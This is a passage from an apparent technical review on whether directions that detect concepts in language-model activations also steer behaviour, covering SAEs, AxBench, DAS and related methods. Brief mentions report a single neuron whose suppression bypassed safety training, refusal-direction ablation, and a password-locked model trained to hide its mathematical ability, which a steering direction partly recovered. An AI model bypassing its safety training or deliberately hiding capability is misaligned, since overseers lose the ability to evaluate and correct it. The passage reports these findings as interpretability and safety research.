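Galeone and colleagues tested whether the cosine between a detector and a control direction predicts which behaviours can be steered, and found that it does not. A format detector computed from activations was nearly perpendicular to the direction that controlled format, just as with invented entities. The cosine of 1 arose only because they had used the same vector as both detector and control direction. The two cases did differ in how well the control direction worked as a detector. The direction that controlled format detected it with an AUC of about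 1, whereas the refusal direction separated invented from real entities with an AUC of only about 0.7.

Even this comparison needs care, because both control directions come from the output vocabulary and act in the last layers, which Arditi and colleagues chose not to search. Making "cannot" more likely as an opening word can produce a refusal even if the model never uses that direction to represent that something is invented. The samples are also small, mostly 20 to 55 questions per condition, and the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma resisted the same steering.

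### Null results on risk and factual errors

Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, studied the realization effect, a finding from behavioural economics that people tend to take more risks after a loss that is still open, such as a fall in the price of shares they hold, than after one they have settled. They computed a difference-in-means direction in Gemma 3 4B from 756 pairs of prompts, each pair describing one open and one settled outcome. The settled prompt had the larger projection onto this direction in 91.1% of another 756 pairs, and in 80.6% of 324 pairs that asked the model to choose a wager or an investment risk.

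Steering had almost no effect on these choices. The median change was zero at every strength and in both directions, for the wager (up to 1,000 Swiss francs) and for a risk rating (1 to 5). The average wager rose by 7 to 15 francs whether Walsh and Barkett steered towards settled or open outcomes, which would be unexpected if the direction controlled risk-taking.

The most likely explanation is that the model makes little use of the distinction. In matched pairs, the difference in projection was almost unrelated to the difference in wagers (r = 0.07). When Walsh and Barkett asked Gemma directly whether an outcome was open or settled, it answered correctly only 52% of the time, although some prompts repeated the instruction by mistake. The conclusion applies only to one layer and to steering at the final token, and about a quarter of the prompts gave no usable comparison. Within those limits,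 the intervention gave reason to doubt that the direction is important, which detection alone would not have done.

In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) report a null result that is harder to interpret. They trained probes to predict whether seven models, with 117 million to 7 billion parameters, would answer trivia questions correctly. They then steered each model along the difference between its mean activations for correct and incorrect answers, at one layer and at the last position before the answer. Steering corrected none of the wrong answers at any of the six strengths tested in each model.

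Detection was already weak, with AUCs between 0.58 and 0.73, and in five of the seven models the model's own confidence in its answer predicted errors better than the direction did. Adding the direction also could not be expected to supply correct answers, because Roy and colleagues added a multiple of the same vector every time, and a direction that separates right from wrong answers doesn't contain the right answer to any particular question. At best, it could have helped a model that already had the correct answer available but favoured another, as may happen with the misconception questions that Cho and colleagues used.

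It is also odd that steering corrected no wrong answers in any of the 42 combinations of model and strength, since even an arbitrary disturbance should turn a few wrong answers into right ones. Without a direction of known effect for comparison, readers can't tell whether the procedure could have detected a success. Roy and colleagues acknowledge that the direction may only be correlated with errors, or that steering at a single position may be too limited.

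### A comparison on 500 concepts

These studies differ in their models, concepts and interventions, so comparing their results directly is risky. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, tested many methods on the same tasks. They took 500 concepts from the labels of SAE features and had a language model write texts that did or did not express each one. Every method that needed labelled data had 144 examples per concept. The researchers tested the resulting directions at two layers of Gemma-2-2B and two of Gemma-2-9B.

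To test detection, Wu and colleagues measured how well each direction separated new texts that expressed the concept from texts that did not, including deliberately difficult ones, such as a text about another sense of the same word. To test steering, they added the direction while the model followed an ordinary instruction. Another language model then rated the reply from 0 to 2 on how well it expressed the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a reply rated 0 on any of them scores 0 overall. They tried 14 steering strengths, chose the best for each concept on half of the instructions and reported scores on the other half.

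| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1, trained for detection and steering together | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| SAE feature with the best detection score | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Vector trained for steering only | 0.912 | 0.026 |
| Main direction of differences between random pairs | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
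| Main direction of variation among positive examples | 0.652 | 0.105 |

The three best detectors have statistically indistinguishable detection scores, but their steering scores differ by more than a factor of five. The linear probe detects almost perfectly but steers slightly worse than the main direction of variation, which is the weakest detector in the table. Across the eight methods, the rank correlation between detection and steering is only about 0.29. As in *The Geometry of Truth*, the difference in means has more causal effect than the probe, although their detection scores are almost the same.

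Detection was also an easy test. A classifier that only counted words reached an AUC of 0.914, so texts that expressed a concept must often have contained telltale vocabulary. Detection scores therefore leave little room to distinguish good directions or good layers. In the smaller model, the difference in means had nearly the same detection score at layer 10 (0.948) and layer 20 (0.946), but its steering score fell from 0.297 to 0.178.

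Choosing a direction by its effect on the output did not guarantee that it would steer well either. Wu and colleagues trained one vector only to make texts about the concept more likely, and it had the lowest steering score of all. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894, well above every steering method. A low score can therefore reflect the limits of adding one fixed vector as well as a poor choice of direction.

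### Where the successes differ from the failures

In the successful cases, the detected property was closely tied to the behaviour, which detection scores don't capture. Harmfulness and refusal coincided almost completely in the data that Arditi and colleagues used. This makes a detection score ambiguous, but also makes detection more likely to pick up whatever produces the behaviour. Galeone and colleagues mention an even closer match from a 2026 study by Kazemi, Chegini and Safi. Suppressing a single neuron was enough to bypass safety training in seven models, and the same neuron detected harmful prompts about as well as a dedicated classifier.

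Aamir and Bin Adil avoided the problem by labelling examples according to what the model did. In the study of invented entities, Gemma made up an answer about 70% of the time, so the label predicted refusal poorly, and the difference between the groups could more easily reflect other things, such as unfamiliar names. The wagers in Walsh and Barkett's study were also only loosely related to the distinction that their direction detected.

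The effect of an intervention also depends on the kind of behaviour. One vector can plausibly produce a refusal or remove a code block, because the required change is similar for every prompt. Correcting a factual error requires a different output for each question, which may explain why Roy and colleagues corrected no errors even though their labels came from the model's own performance. Getting a model to keep a correct answer when the user objects is easier, because the answer is already in the conversation.

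The interventions also differed in scope. Arditi and colleagues ablated their directions in every layer, as did Aamir and Bin Adil, while the two studies that found no effect steered at one layer and one token position at a time. Some of the failures might disappear with a broader intervention, but there are too few studies to separate this explanation from the others.

A failure counts against the two-step method only if the network had a better direction to find. The null result on risk doesn't count against it, because the first step produced a direction that the model apparently didn't use and the second step ruled it out. The result on invented entities is more ambiguous. A ranking by detection would have put the refusal direction (AUC 0.7) far below the others. But that direction didn't steer better than the vocabulary detector in the small trial, so the result is only weak evidence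 that detection had discarded the direction that mattered.

In AxBench, ReFT-r1 found directions that steered more than five times as well as the probe's for the same concepts, layers and examples. So the probe's low score can't simply mean that the models had no directions for influencing these concepts. A researcher who tested only the probe's directions would have seen little effect and might have concluded that the concepts could be steered only weakly, which would have been wrong on average.

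However, the steering score is higher for text that expresses a concept, and Wu and colleagues trained ReFT-r1 partly to produce such text. A direction that makes a model write about the Golden Gate Bridge isn't necessarily the one it uses to recognise the bridge when reading. The comparison shows that detection can miss directions that steer a model effectively. To show that detection also misses the model's own representation, researchers would need evidence that the direction that steers better mediates the behaviour when the model runs without intervention.

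## Choosing among the features of a sparse autoencoder

Unlike a probe or a difference in means, which gives one candidate direction per concept, a sparse autoencoder gives thousands at once, so researchers have to choose among them. Each feature is a direction in the autoencoder's dictionary together with a coefficient that measures how active it is on a given input. Researchers usually train the autoencoder, label its features, pick one whose label matches the concept they want, and only then intervene on it. In AxBench, features chosen by their labels steered far worse than ReFT-r1's directions. Either the dictionaries lacked good directions or the labels led to the wrong ones.

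### A training objective that ignores the output

The standard SAE loss penalises reconstruction errors and large coefficients, and neither penalty depends on the network's output. Training therefore rewards the SAE for capturing whatever makes activations vary, whether or not later layers use it.

Suppose an activation has two independent coordinates with mean zero. The first, h₁, has variance 4, and the rest of the network doesn't use it. The second, h₂, has variance 0.04, and the output score is 10h₂. If the SAE has room for only one of them, leaving out h₁ adds 4 to the average squared error without changing the score. Leaving out h₂ adds only 0.04 to the error but removes all the variation in the score, which has a variance of 100 × 0.04 = 4. With a small sparsity penalty, training will therefore keep h₁. Real dictionaries have far more room, but the loss still favors directions by how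 much they reduce reconstruction error, not by how much they affect the output.

Even when a dictionary recovers the right directions, their effects still have to be tested. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) illustrates this with a toy model whose true features are known. In one check, the dictionary direction that best matched the true feature pointed exactly opposite to it. Steering along that direction pushed the output into a range that the model clips to zero, so the measured effect was 0.0 despite the good match.

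### Labels describe causes

Researchers usually label a feature based on the text that activates it most, so the label describes what activates the feature and may not describe how the feature affects the output.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, measured how often the concept that activates a feature differs from the concept the feature promotes. They built a language-model agent that describes the inputs that activate a feature, separately describes the tokens that become more likely when the feature is amplified, and tests both descriptions. They ran it on 250 features from five layers of Gemma-2-2B, and both descriptions passed for 215. For 29.3% of these, the two descriptions expressed the same concept. One such feature responds to construction materials and promotes words like "mortar" and "limestone". For 63.7%, the concepts were different but related, as with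 a feature that responds to tourism and promotes "Malibu" and "Kauai". For the remaining 7.0%, the concepts had no evident connection, as with a feature that responds to the word "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst".

The combined figure of 70.7% makes labels look worse than they are, because it depends on how strictly one defines "the same concept". Liu, Li and colleagues count a feature that responds to trucks and promotes "freight" and "loading" as a mismatch, but someone who steered with it would probably get roughly the text they expected. A feature that responds to "alone" and promotes "disgusting" and "cruel" would surprise them.

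### Input scores and output scores

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured this distinction with two numbers per feature. Both numbers start from the logit lens, which applies the network's final word-scoring step directly to the feature's dictionary direction. This gives the 20 tokens that the direction would promote most if no later layer changed it.

The input score is the share of the feature's most activating tokens that appear in this list. To find those tokens, Arad and colleagues took up to 100 sentences on which the feature was strongly active and picked the most activating token in each.

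The output score requires an intervention. They amplified the feature while the model processed the neutral prompt "In my experience," and found the listed token that now ranked highest among the model's predictions. If that token has rank r and probability p in a vocabulary of size V, its support is

P = (1 − r/V) · p

and the output score is P with the intervention minus P without it. If amplification makes a listed token the model's top prediction with a probability of 0.8, and the token was very unlikely before, the score is about 0.8.

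Features rarely have both a high input score and a high output score. Across 100 random features from every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, input scores were high and output scores were close to zero in the first half of the network. The pattern reversed in the last third, and both scores were low in between. This makes sense for a model that predicts the next word. Early layers process the current word, and the next word is seldom the same one. A late feature that promotes "hair" has to be active before "hair" appears, so the tokens that activate it will usually be different words.

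A feature with a low output score can still affect the output. One feature in layer 8 responds to the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score of only 0.000005. When Arad and colleagues steered with it strongly, the model wrote "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". The feature clearly influenced the output, but "school" was not among its listed tokens. The output score measures only whether a feature promotes those tokens, which is a narrower question than whether the network uses the feature.

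For steering towards a concept, the narrower property is often the one that matters. Without a filter, steered texts averaged 0.5 to 0.6 listed tokens. Keeping only features with output scores of at least 0.9 raised this to between 1.1 and 1.4, while discarding features at random made no significant difference. This test is partly circular, since it counts the same tokens that define the output score. AxBench, where another model judges the text, is more independent. On Gemma-2-9B, filtering raised the SAE score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. Arad and colleagues claim a two- to threefold improvement, but they compare their results with AxBench's published scores, which were lower than their own scores without a filter.

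AxBench pairs each concept with one feature, so discarding a feature also discards its concept. The filtered average therefore covers only the concepts that passed, whereas the published averages for ReFT-r1 (0.630 and 0.401) cover all of them. Filtering shows which concepts an SAE can steer, but it doesn't find better features for the others.

The benefit may also depend on the model. Liu, Li and colleagues repeated the comparison at layer 20 of the smaller Gemma-2-2B, averaging steering scores over every possible share of concepts retained. Their filter, which used the descriptions of both inputs and outputs, did 23.2% better than no filter and 30.5% better than filtering by the output score. These figures imply that filtering by the output score did about 6% worse than no filter.

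### Interpretability and steering across 90 dictionaries

If labels are a poor guide to effects, an SAE with clearer features may not be better for steering. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three models, using five architectures and six sparsity levels. To score interpretability, they had a language model describe a feature from examples, then predict which new passages would activate it. They scored steering with AxBench's method on 100 features per SAE.

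Kendall's rank correlation between the SAEs' interpretability and steering scores was 0.298 (95% interval 0.159 to 0.419). If there are no ties, this means that the more interpretable SAE of a pair was also better for steering about 65% of the time. Among SAEs of similar sparsity, the average correlation was only 0.17, with an interval that includes zero, so differences in sparsity may explain some of the overall correlation. The comparison is between whole SAEs, so it doesn't show whether the more interpretable features within one SAE steer better.

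Wang and colleagues then proposed selecting features by how much they change the model's confidence in its next token. In the version they used, confidence is C = −log p, where p is the probability of the most likely token, so a lower C means a more confident model. They amplified each feature and computed the change in C. If amplification raises the top probability from 0.5 to 0.8, for example, C falls by 0.47. They favoured features with large changes in either direction, without using any concept or label.

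| Model | No selection | Selected by output score | Selected by change in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.133 | 0.233 | 0.328 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.171 | 0.292 | 0.399 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.142 | 0.255 | 0.289 |

Wang and colleagues report an average improvement of 52.52% over the output score, but this is the difference between the two methods' percentage gains over no selection. The scores in the table are 41%, 37% and 13% higher than those for the output score. Some of this advantage may arise because they tried several subsets of features for each SAE and kept the one that steered best.

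After selection, the correlation between interpretability and steering fell to 0.08, which is indistinguishable from zero. Wang and colleagues infer that interpretability is irrelevant, or even harmful, among the features that steer best. Their data don't quite support this, because the steering score covered only the selected features while the interpretability score still described the whole SAE. The scores therefore don't show whether the selected features were easy or hard to interpret.

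### Selection by similarity and geometry

Some recent work tries to improve selection without measuring effects on the output. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, studied methods that steer with about 100 features at once. These methods rank features by statistics such as the difference in their average coefficients between desired and undesired text. Liu, Wang and Zou kept the top 50 features and replaced the other 50 with features drawn at random from those ranked between 50 and 150. Some of the resulting sets steered better than the original 100.

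They attribute this to feature splitting, in which an SAE divides one concept among several features with similar directions. Some of these features rank high and others low, even if they steer equally well. They therefore take the top-ranked features and add the features whose directions are most similar to them. This helped in all 24 comparisons on two models, but the median gain was only about 1.2 percentage points. The largest gain was in a detoxification task, where success rose from 80.8% to 85.3%. Features with similar directions don't always have similar labels. For example, a feature about values in relationships had a neighbour about programming errors.

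Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, asked whether the layout of the dictionary predicts how strongly a feature must be amplified. For each feature, they found the smallest strength that raised a model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points. Features whose directions had many close neighbours needed less amplification. In Gemma-2-9B at layer 20, the rank correlation between this crowding and the required strength was −0.546. The correlation was much weaker in Llama-3.1-8B and disappeared in Qwen3-8B among the features that could reach the threshold.

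The proposed explanation is that steering along a direction also moves the activation along its neighbours. If two directions of unit length have a cosine of 0.4, a step of 5 along one is also a step of 2 along the other. Consistent with this, the neighbours of easily steered features were about 3.4 times as closely aligned with refusal as those of features that were hard to steer. If the explanation is right, part of the measured effect comes from the neighbours, which makes the intervention less specific to the chosen feature. Khan and colleagues had already discarded features that did not change the output distribution, so they were using geometry to rank candidates that had passed a causal test.

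Preliminary experiments on three models raise a more basic doubt about whether networks respond differently to SAE directions than to random ones. Researchers rotated activations in an early layer towards various directions and measured the change near the end of the network. A small rotation along a difference in means, such as the one between English and Mandarin prompts, had a large effect. SAE directions needed much larger rotations and mostly behaved like random ones, which fits the objection that a dictionary may reflect its training data more than the network's computation. But the comparison favours the difference in means, because switching language changes many things at once, while a single SAE feature may represent something narrow. The researchers also chose SAE features mainly because they were active on the prompts, and features with large effects on the output might have done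 better.

### Estimating effects from gradients

Choosing features by their activation statistics has a limit that more data of the same kind may not remove. In the earlier example of a layer that stores a value twice, the activations and outputs are the same whichever copy the later layers read, so they can't show which copy to steer along. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) proves a general version of this limit. If an intervention moves activations, on average, in a direction along which the observed activations never vary, its effect could have any size and either sign and still be consistent with the observed activations and outputs.

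In their experiments, almost all of the typical steering step lay outside the range of observed variation, partly because they compared at most 11 prompts at a time in spaces with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. With more prompts, more of the step would fall inside that range.

A gradient supplies what the observations lack. Guo and colleagues estimate the effect of an intervention Δ on an output score F as the average over prompts of

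Δ(h) · ∇F(h)

which takes one backward pass per prompt. For steering, this is the earlier approximation αg·v. They tested it on four combinations of model and SAE. When ablating a single feature changed the output, the gradient predicted the direction of the change in 91% to 97% of cases, compared with 17% to 35% for a linear probe. Many of the probe's failures were predictions of no change, because it read only the final token and the feature was active at earlier ones.

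Using the gradient also changed which features ranked highest. In 28 comparisons, Guo and colleagues steered with each candidate at a strength equal to its largest observed coefficient. The gradient estimate ranked the most effective candidate first in 16 comparisons, a statistical importance measure in 3, and the probe's coefficient in 1. At five times that strength, the gradient estimate was very inaccurate for most features, because a gradient describes only the effect of small changes.

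Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, had used similar estimates to find groups of features that produce a behaviour together. They define a feature's indirect effect with an interchange intervention. Take the prompts "The teacher" and "The teachers", and let m be the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is". If a feature has coefficient a on the first prompt and a′ on the second, its indirect effect is the change in m when a′ replaces a while the model processes the first prompt. The approximation is

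effect ≈ (∂m/∂a) · (a′ − a)

Two forward passes and one backward pass give this estimate for every feature at once. The estimate was too low in some early layers, so Marks and colleagues averaged the gradient over ten points between the two values. They kept features whose estimated effect exceeded a threshold, then estimated the connections between them in the same way. The result is a circuit, a small network of features that accounts for the behaviour.

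In Pythia-70M, a small language model, about 100 components explained most of the performance on subject-verb agreement, whereas explaining half of it took around 1,500 neurons. The 100 or so components included both SAE features and the SAEs' reconstruction errors. When Marks and colleagues removed the errors in the residual stream, performance dropped severely, so the SAEs had missed something the model needed.

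A second experiment shows that labels can still be useful. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier on Pythia's activations to distinguish professors from nurses, using only biographies of male professors and female nurses. On a balanced test set, its predictions matched gender 87.4% of the time and profession only 61.9%. The researchers found the 67 features most responsible for its decisions, read the text that activated each one and the tokens it promoted, and judged 55 irrelevant to profession. Ablating those 55 raised accuracy on profession to 88.5% and reduced accuracy on gender to 54.0%, close to chance. Ablating random features had almost no effect. The researchers estimated the features' causal effects before interpreting them, the reverse of the usual order.

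### Training the dictionary on the output

Selection can't add a direction that the dictionary lacks. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, therefore changed the training objective. They insert the SAE's reconstruction into the network, run the remaining layers, and compare the new output probabilities ŷ with the original ones y:

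KL(ŷ, y) + φ‖z‖₁

The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two distributions are identical. The coefficient φ sets the weight of the usual penalty on the coefficients z. In the earlier example with two coordinates, this loss would keep h₂, because leaving out h₁ doesn't change the output.

An SAE trained this way might reproduce the output through computations that the network doesn't normally use. Braun and colleagues therefore trained a third kind of SAE with an additional penalty on differences between the new and original activations in all later layers. The table compares three SAEs from layer 6 of GPT-2 small that worsen the model's predictions by similar amounts.

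| Training objective | Features active per token | Features in use overall | Increase in prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Output and later activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The standard SAE needs about twice as many active features as either alternative, so many of its features must matter little to the output. A larger dictionary or twice as much training data didn't noticeably help it. The concern about alternative routes was justified, since the SAE trained only on the output produced activations in later layers that were very different from the originals. Adding the penalty brought these activations about as close to the originals as the standard SAE did. The alternatives took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train as the standard SAE. Braun and colleagues found no loss of interpretability for the version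 with the penalty.

This objective favours features that matter on average across ordinary text, so the SAE might not learn a feature that matters only for a rare behaviour. The loss also measures how well the dictionary works as a whole, so researchers still have to intervene on individual features to find out what each one does.

### Whether better selection rescues the two-step method

The selection rules that improved steering most clearly all use the network's response. The output score and the change in confidence each require an intervention, and a gradient estimates the effect of one. A researcher who uses these rules has therefore run a rough causal test before choosing a feature. Adding similar features, which uses no information about the output, gave mostly small gains. The studies use different tasks, so their numbers aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that better selection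 comes largely from using causal information in the first step, when researchers look for features.

Finding features and testing them remain partly separate, because training fixes a standard dictionary before anyone measures an effect. The researcher chooses from a finite list and can't adjust thousands of numbers until the output changes. This makes it less likely that the search will produce a direction like the one Makelov and colleagues constructed from a disconnected neuron and a dormant one. The inputs that activate a feature also still provide a partly independent check on what it represents, as in the experiment with biographies.

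The finite list of features is also this approach's main weakness, because it may not contain the direction a researcher needs. End-to-end training makes such gaps less likely, but it uses the network's output to shape the candidate features.

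## Searching for directions by their causal effect

A joint search uses the network's output to find a direction for a single concept, much as end-to-end training uses it to learn a whole dictionary of directions. The researcher starts with an arbitrary direction, intervenes on it, compares the network's response with the response the concept should produce, and adjusts the direction until the two match. The researcher doesn't need to propose a candidate first, because the intervention guides the search instead of testing a direction that has already been found.

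### Distributed alignment search on a small network

The best-known joint search is distributed alignment search (DAS). *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced it to replace a slower procedure in which researchers tried one group of neurons after another and assumed that each concept had its own neurons.

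Their smallest example is a network that computes the logical AND of two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each of which is 0 or 1. Its hidden activation is

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

and it answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8. Both neurons mix the two inputs, because the weights rotate the input by 20°.

DAS needs a causal model, which is a hypothesis about the network's intermediate steps written as a small program. Here the variable V₁ copies the first input, V₂ copies the second, and the output is V₁ AND V₂. Suppose a researcher wants to find where the network stores V₁.

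The researcher takes two inputs, a base and a source, and works out what the causal model would output for the base if V₁ had its value from the source. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, V₁ changes from 0 to 1 and the predicted output is "true". The first neuron fails this test. Replacing its base value of −0.34 with its source value of 0.60 gives the activation (0.60, 0.94), which sums to 1.54, so the network still outputs "false".

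DAS therefore rotates the activation before swapping anything. It multiplies the base and source activations by a rotation matrix, replaces k of the base's rotated coordinates with the source's, and rotates the result back. If k is 1, these steps reduce to

h_b + d dᵀ(h_s − h_b)

where h_b and h_s are the base and source activations and d is a vector of length one. This is the interchange intervention along a single direction described earlier, except that d is now unknown. The search starts from a random rotation, performs the swap on many pairs, and measures how far the network's outputs are from the causal model's predictions. Gradient descent then adjusts the rotation to reduce the error, while the network's own weights stay fixed.

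In this network, d = (0.94, 0.34) works because the projection of h onto d is exactly x₁. For the same base and source, the swap gives (0.60, 1.28), whose entries sum to 1.88, and the network outputs "true" as predicted.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the causal model's prediction. Swapping along the direction d produces a match for all 16 possible pairs of base and source, and swapping the first neuron produces a match for 15, or 94%. The neuron's score is less impressive than it looks, because the output would match for 12 of the 16 pairs without any swap. A perfect score determines the direction only roughly, since any d at an angle between about 14° and 23° gets all 16 pairs right.

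Geiger and colleagues also reached 100% IIA on two harder tasks. In one, a network received two pairs of objects and had to answer "true" if the objects matched in both pairs or in neither. DAS found a separate subspace for each comparison. In the other, a language model judged whether one sentence entailed another when they differed in a single word, such as "dog" and "mammal". DAS found a subspace that behaved like a variable for whether the first word entails the second. On closer analysis, this subspace held separate representations of the two words' identities and no representation of the relation between them. The subspaces in the first task could not be broken down this way. A perfect IIA therefore does not always establish what a subspace represents.

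### Learning the size of the subspace

DAS requires the researcher to choose k, and trying every value for an activation with 1,024 entries would take 1,024 searches. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) removed this step with a variant called Boundless DAS. It gives each rotated coordinate a weight between 0 (keep the base value) and 1 (use the source value), and learns the boundary between the coordinates it keeps and the ones it swaps. The boundary is gradual at first and sharpens during training, until every weight is either 0 or 1.

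Wu and colleagues applied the method to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. The prompt asked Alpaca to say yes only if a price lay between two given amounts. They wrote four causal models that would all solve the task, so they could not tell from Alpaca's answers alone which one it followed. The first checks whether the price is above the lower limit before deciding, and the second checks both limits separately. The third computes the midpoint of the range and the price's distance from it, and the fourth stores the range as a single unit.

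The two models that check limits reached an IIA of at least 85%, which was also Alpaca's accuracy on the task. The other two peaked at about 72%. Random rotations scored about 50% for the first two models and 60% for the others, so the gap is wider when measured against these baselines. DAS results can therefore count against a hypothesis as well as support one. But a low score may also mean that gradient descent got stuck, so Wu and colleagues ran each search three times and reported the best result.

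### Comparisons with directions found by detection

If detection misses directions that matter, a joint search should find directions with larger effects. Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, tested this on 29 grammatical tasks. In one, the base is "The author near the senators", which should continue with "is", and the source is "The authors near the senators", which should continue with "are". Each method supplied one direction, and the researchers swapped the projection onto it. They scored the swap by

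log [ p(is)/p(are) before the swap × p(are)/p(is) after it ]

If "is" is nine times as likely as "are" before the swap and "are" is nine times as likely afterwards, the score is log 81, or about 4.4. A score of 0 means no effect.

They repeated the experiment with arbitrary words as a control. In a task about gender, for example, they replaced "he" with "dog" and "she" with "give" and ran DAS again. The network has no reason to connect gender with these words, so an effect here suggests that the method can force almost any output. As in Hewitt and Liang's work on probes, selectivity is the real score minus the control score. These are the averages for the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters:

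| Method | Score on the real tasks | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 9.95 | 2.48 |
| Linear probe | 3.42 | 3.79 |
| Difference in means | 2.91 | 2.85 |
| Main direction of variation | 1.81 | 1.50 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Random direction | 0.01 | 0.02 |

On the real tasks, DAS shifted the relative odds of the two words by a factor of about 21,000, compared with about 31 for the probe, but its selectivity was lower. Arora and colleagues conclude that much of DAS's advantage comes from its access to the network's outputs during training.

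The control penalizes DAS more than the other methods. A probe's direction depends only on how the inputs divide into two classes, which the control leaves unchanged. The probe therefore can't adapt to "dog" and "give", and its selectivity is bound to be close to its score on the real task. The control gives good reason to discount the size of the DAS effect, but it doesn't show that the probe's direction is closer to the one the network uses.

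Linear discriminant analysis barely beat a random direction, although it uses the formula given earlier for the best detector, Σ⁻¹δ. With only 400 training examples and thousands of entries per activation, it probably put large weights on directions that hardly vary, as Emneby and colleagues' analysis would predict. The probe did better than the difference in means, whereas in AxBench it did worse. AxBench intervenes by adding a multiple of the direction, while *CausalGym* swaps values along it. For most models, Arora and colleagues also trained the probe with two settings and reported the better one.

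DAS both chooses directions by their causal effect and constructs new ones. A later benchmark, *MIB* (the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), separates the two by comparing DAS with SAE features and with neurons, meaning the individual entries of the activation vector. The features and neurons were chosen by training a set of on-off switches to select the combination whose interchange best matched a causal model, rather than by detection. All three methods therefore used causal effects, but only DAS could change the directions.

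One of the causal models, for addition, has a variable for carrying the one. If the base is 17 + 25 and the source is 30 + 47, which needs no carry, swapping this variable should change the answer from 42 to 32. The table gives the IIA in percent for Llama-3.1 8B, averaged over layers, with the best layer in parentheses.

| Variable | DAS | Plain neurons | SAE features | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
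| Position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question | 77 (91) | 66 (73) | 58 (65) | 46 (68) |
| Letter of the right answer | 94 (100) | 86 (100) | 80 (99) | 77 (100) |
| Continent of a city | 75 (83) | 68 (80) | 64 (72) | 53 (62) |
| Carrying the one | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |

DAS had the highest average for all four variables, and SAE features did worse than plain neurons. Choosing SAE features by their effects improved steering in the previous section, but here the same kind of selection did not make up for the limits of the dictionary. This suggests that constructing new directions has benefits that selecting existing features does not.

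The result for carrying was weak, and in Gemma-2 2B every method performed at chance. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may have no variable for carrying, or may represent it in a way that a linear subspace can't capture. Null results from a joint search are therefore ambiguous too.

In a follow-up on the same benchmark, a team added nonlinear functions to DAS during training. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report that the simpler of the team's two versions raised the average for continents from 75 to 84 and for countries from 58 to 70, but barely changed the average for carrying (53, compared with 54). They caution that such flexible methods can find variables that the model doesn't have.

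### Matched pairs instead of a causal model

A researcher who can't write down a causal model may still be able to write pairs of inputs that differ only in the concept, such as "but her favorite color is" and "but his favorite color is". In an early forum post, Fabien, a researcher at SaferAI, used such pairs in a method called Causal Direction Extraction. The method copies the projection onto a direction d from the first sentence into the second, then adjusts d until the model's predictions for the second sentence match those for the first. Because the target is the model's own output, nobody has to specify the right answer. The method still assumes a very simple causal model, in which a single concept accounts for every difference within a pair.

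In GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, ordinary probes did almost as badly as the difference between the output vectors for "she" and "he". The direction from Causal Direction Extraction worked well and also worked in French, though the training sentences were in English. But RLACE, which looks for a direction whose removal prevents linear classifiers from detecting gender, did nearly as well without using the model's output, so a better method based on detection can close much of the gap.

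The technique also didn't work well for political affiliation. Fabien later became less enthusiastic after finding that it worked much less well than on hand-written sentences when he used ordinary web text with names and pronouns swapped automatically. Methods based on the difference in means still worked reasonably well on that text. Ablating the gender direction also didn't consistently reduce bias on standard tests. The swapped text probably didn't fit the method's assumption well, since changing a name can change more than gender.

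### Finding large effects before knowing what they mean

Deep causal transcoding dispenses with the concept altogether. It looks for directions in an early layer that cause large changes in a much later one, and leaves their interpretation until afterwards. Let Δ(θ) be the average change in the later layer's activations when one adds a vector θ in the early layer. The method approximates this function by a sum of simple units:

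Δ(θ) ≈ Σ αᵢ σ(vᵢ·θ) uᵢ

Each unit responds when θ points along its input direction vᵢ and then shifts the later activations along its output direction uᵢ. The number αᵢ sets the strength of the effect, and σ is a fixed function. If σ is linear, the solution comes from a standard decomposition of the Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which each later coordinate changes with each earlier one. An exponential σ also captures how the effects change with larger steps and worked better in practice.

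The two layers need to be far apart because the effects of most random changes fade as they pass through a network. A direction whose effect persists through ten or more layers is more likely to matter for behaviour. The researcher then steers with each vᵢ and reads the resulting text to find out what the direction does.

The method learned 512 directions in a 7-billion-parameter model from a single prompt, taking about 30 seconds on one high-end processor. Another experiment applied the method to a model trained to hide its mathematical ability unless the prompt contained a password. The best direction raised accuracy on a mathematics test from 3% to 23%, recovering about a third of the hidden performance.

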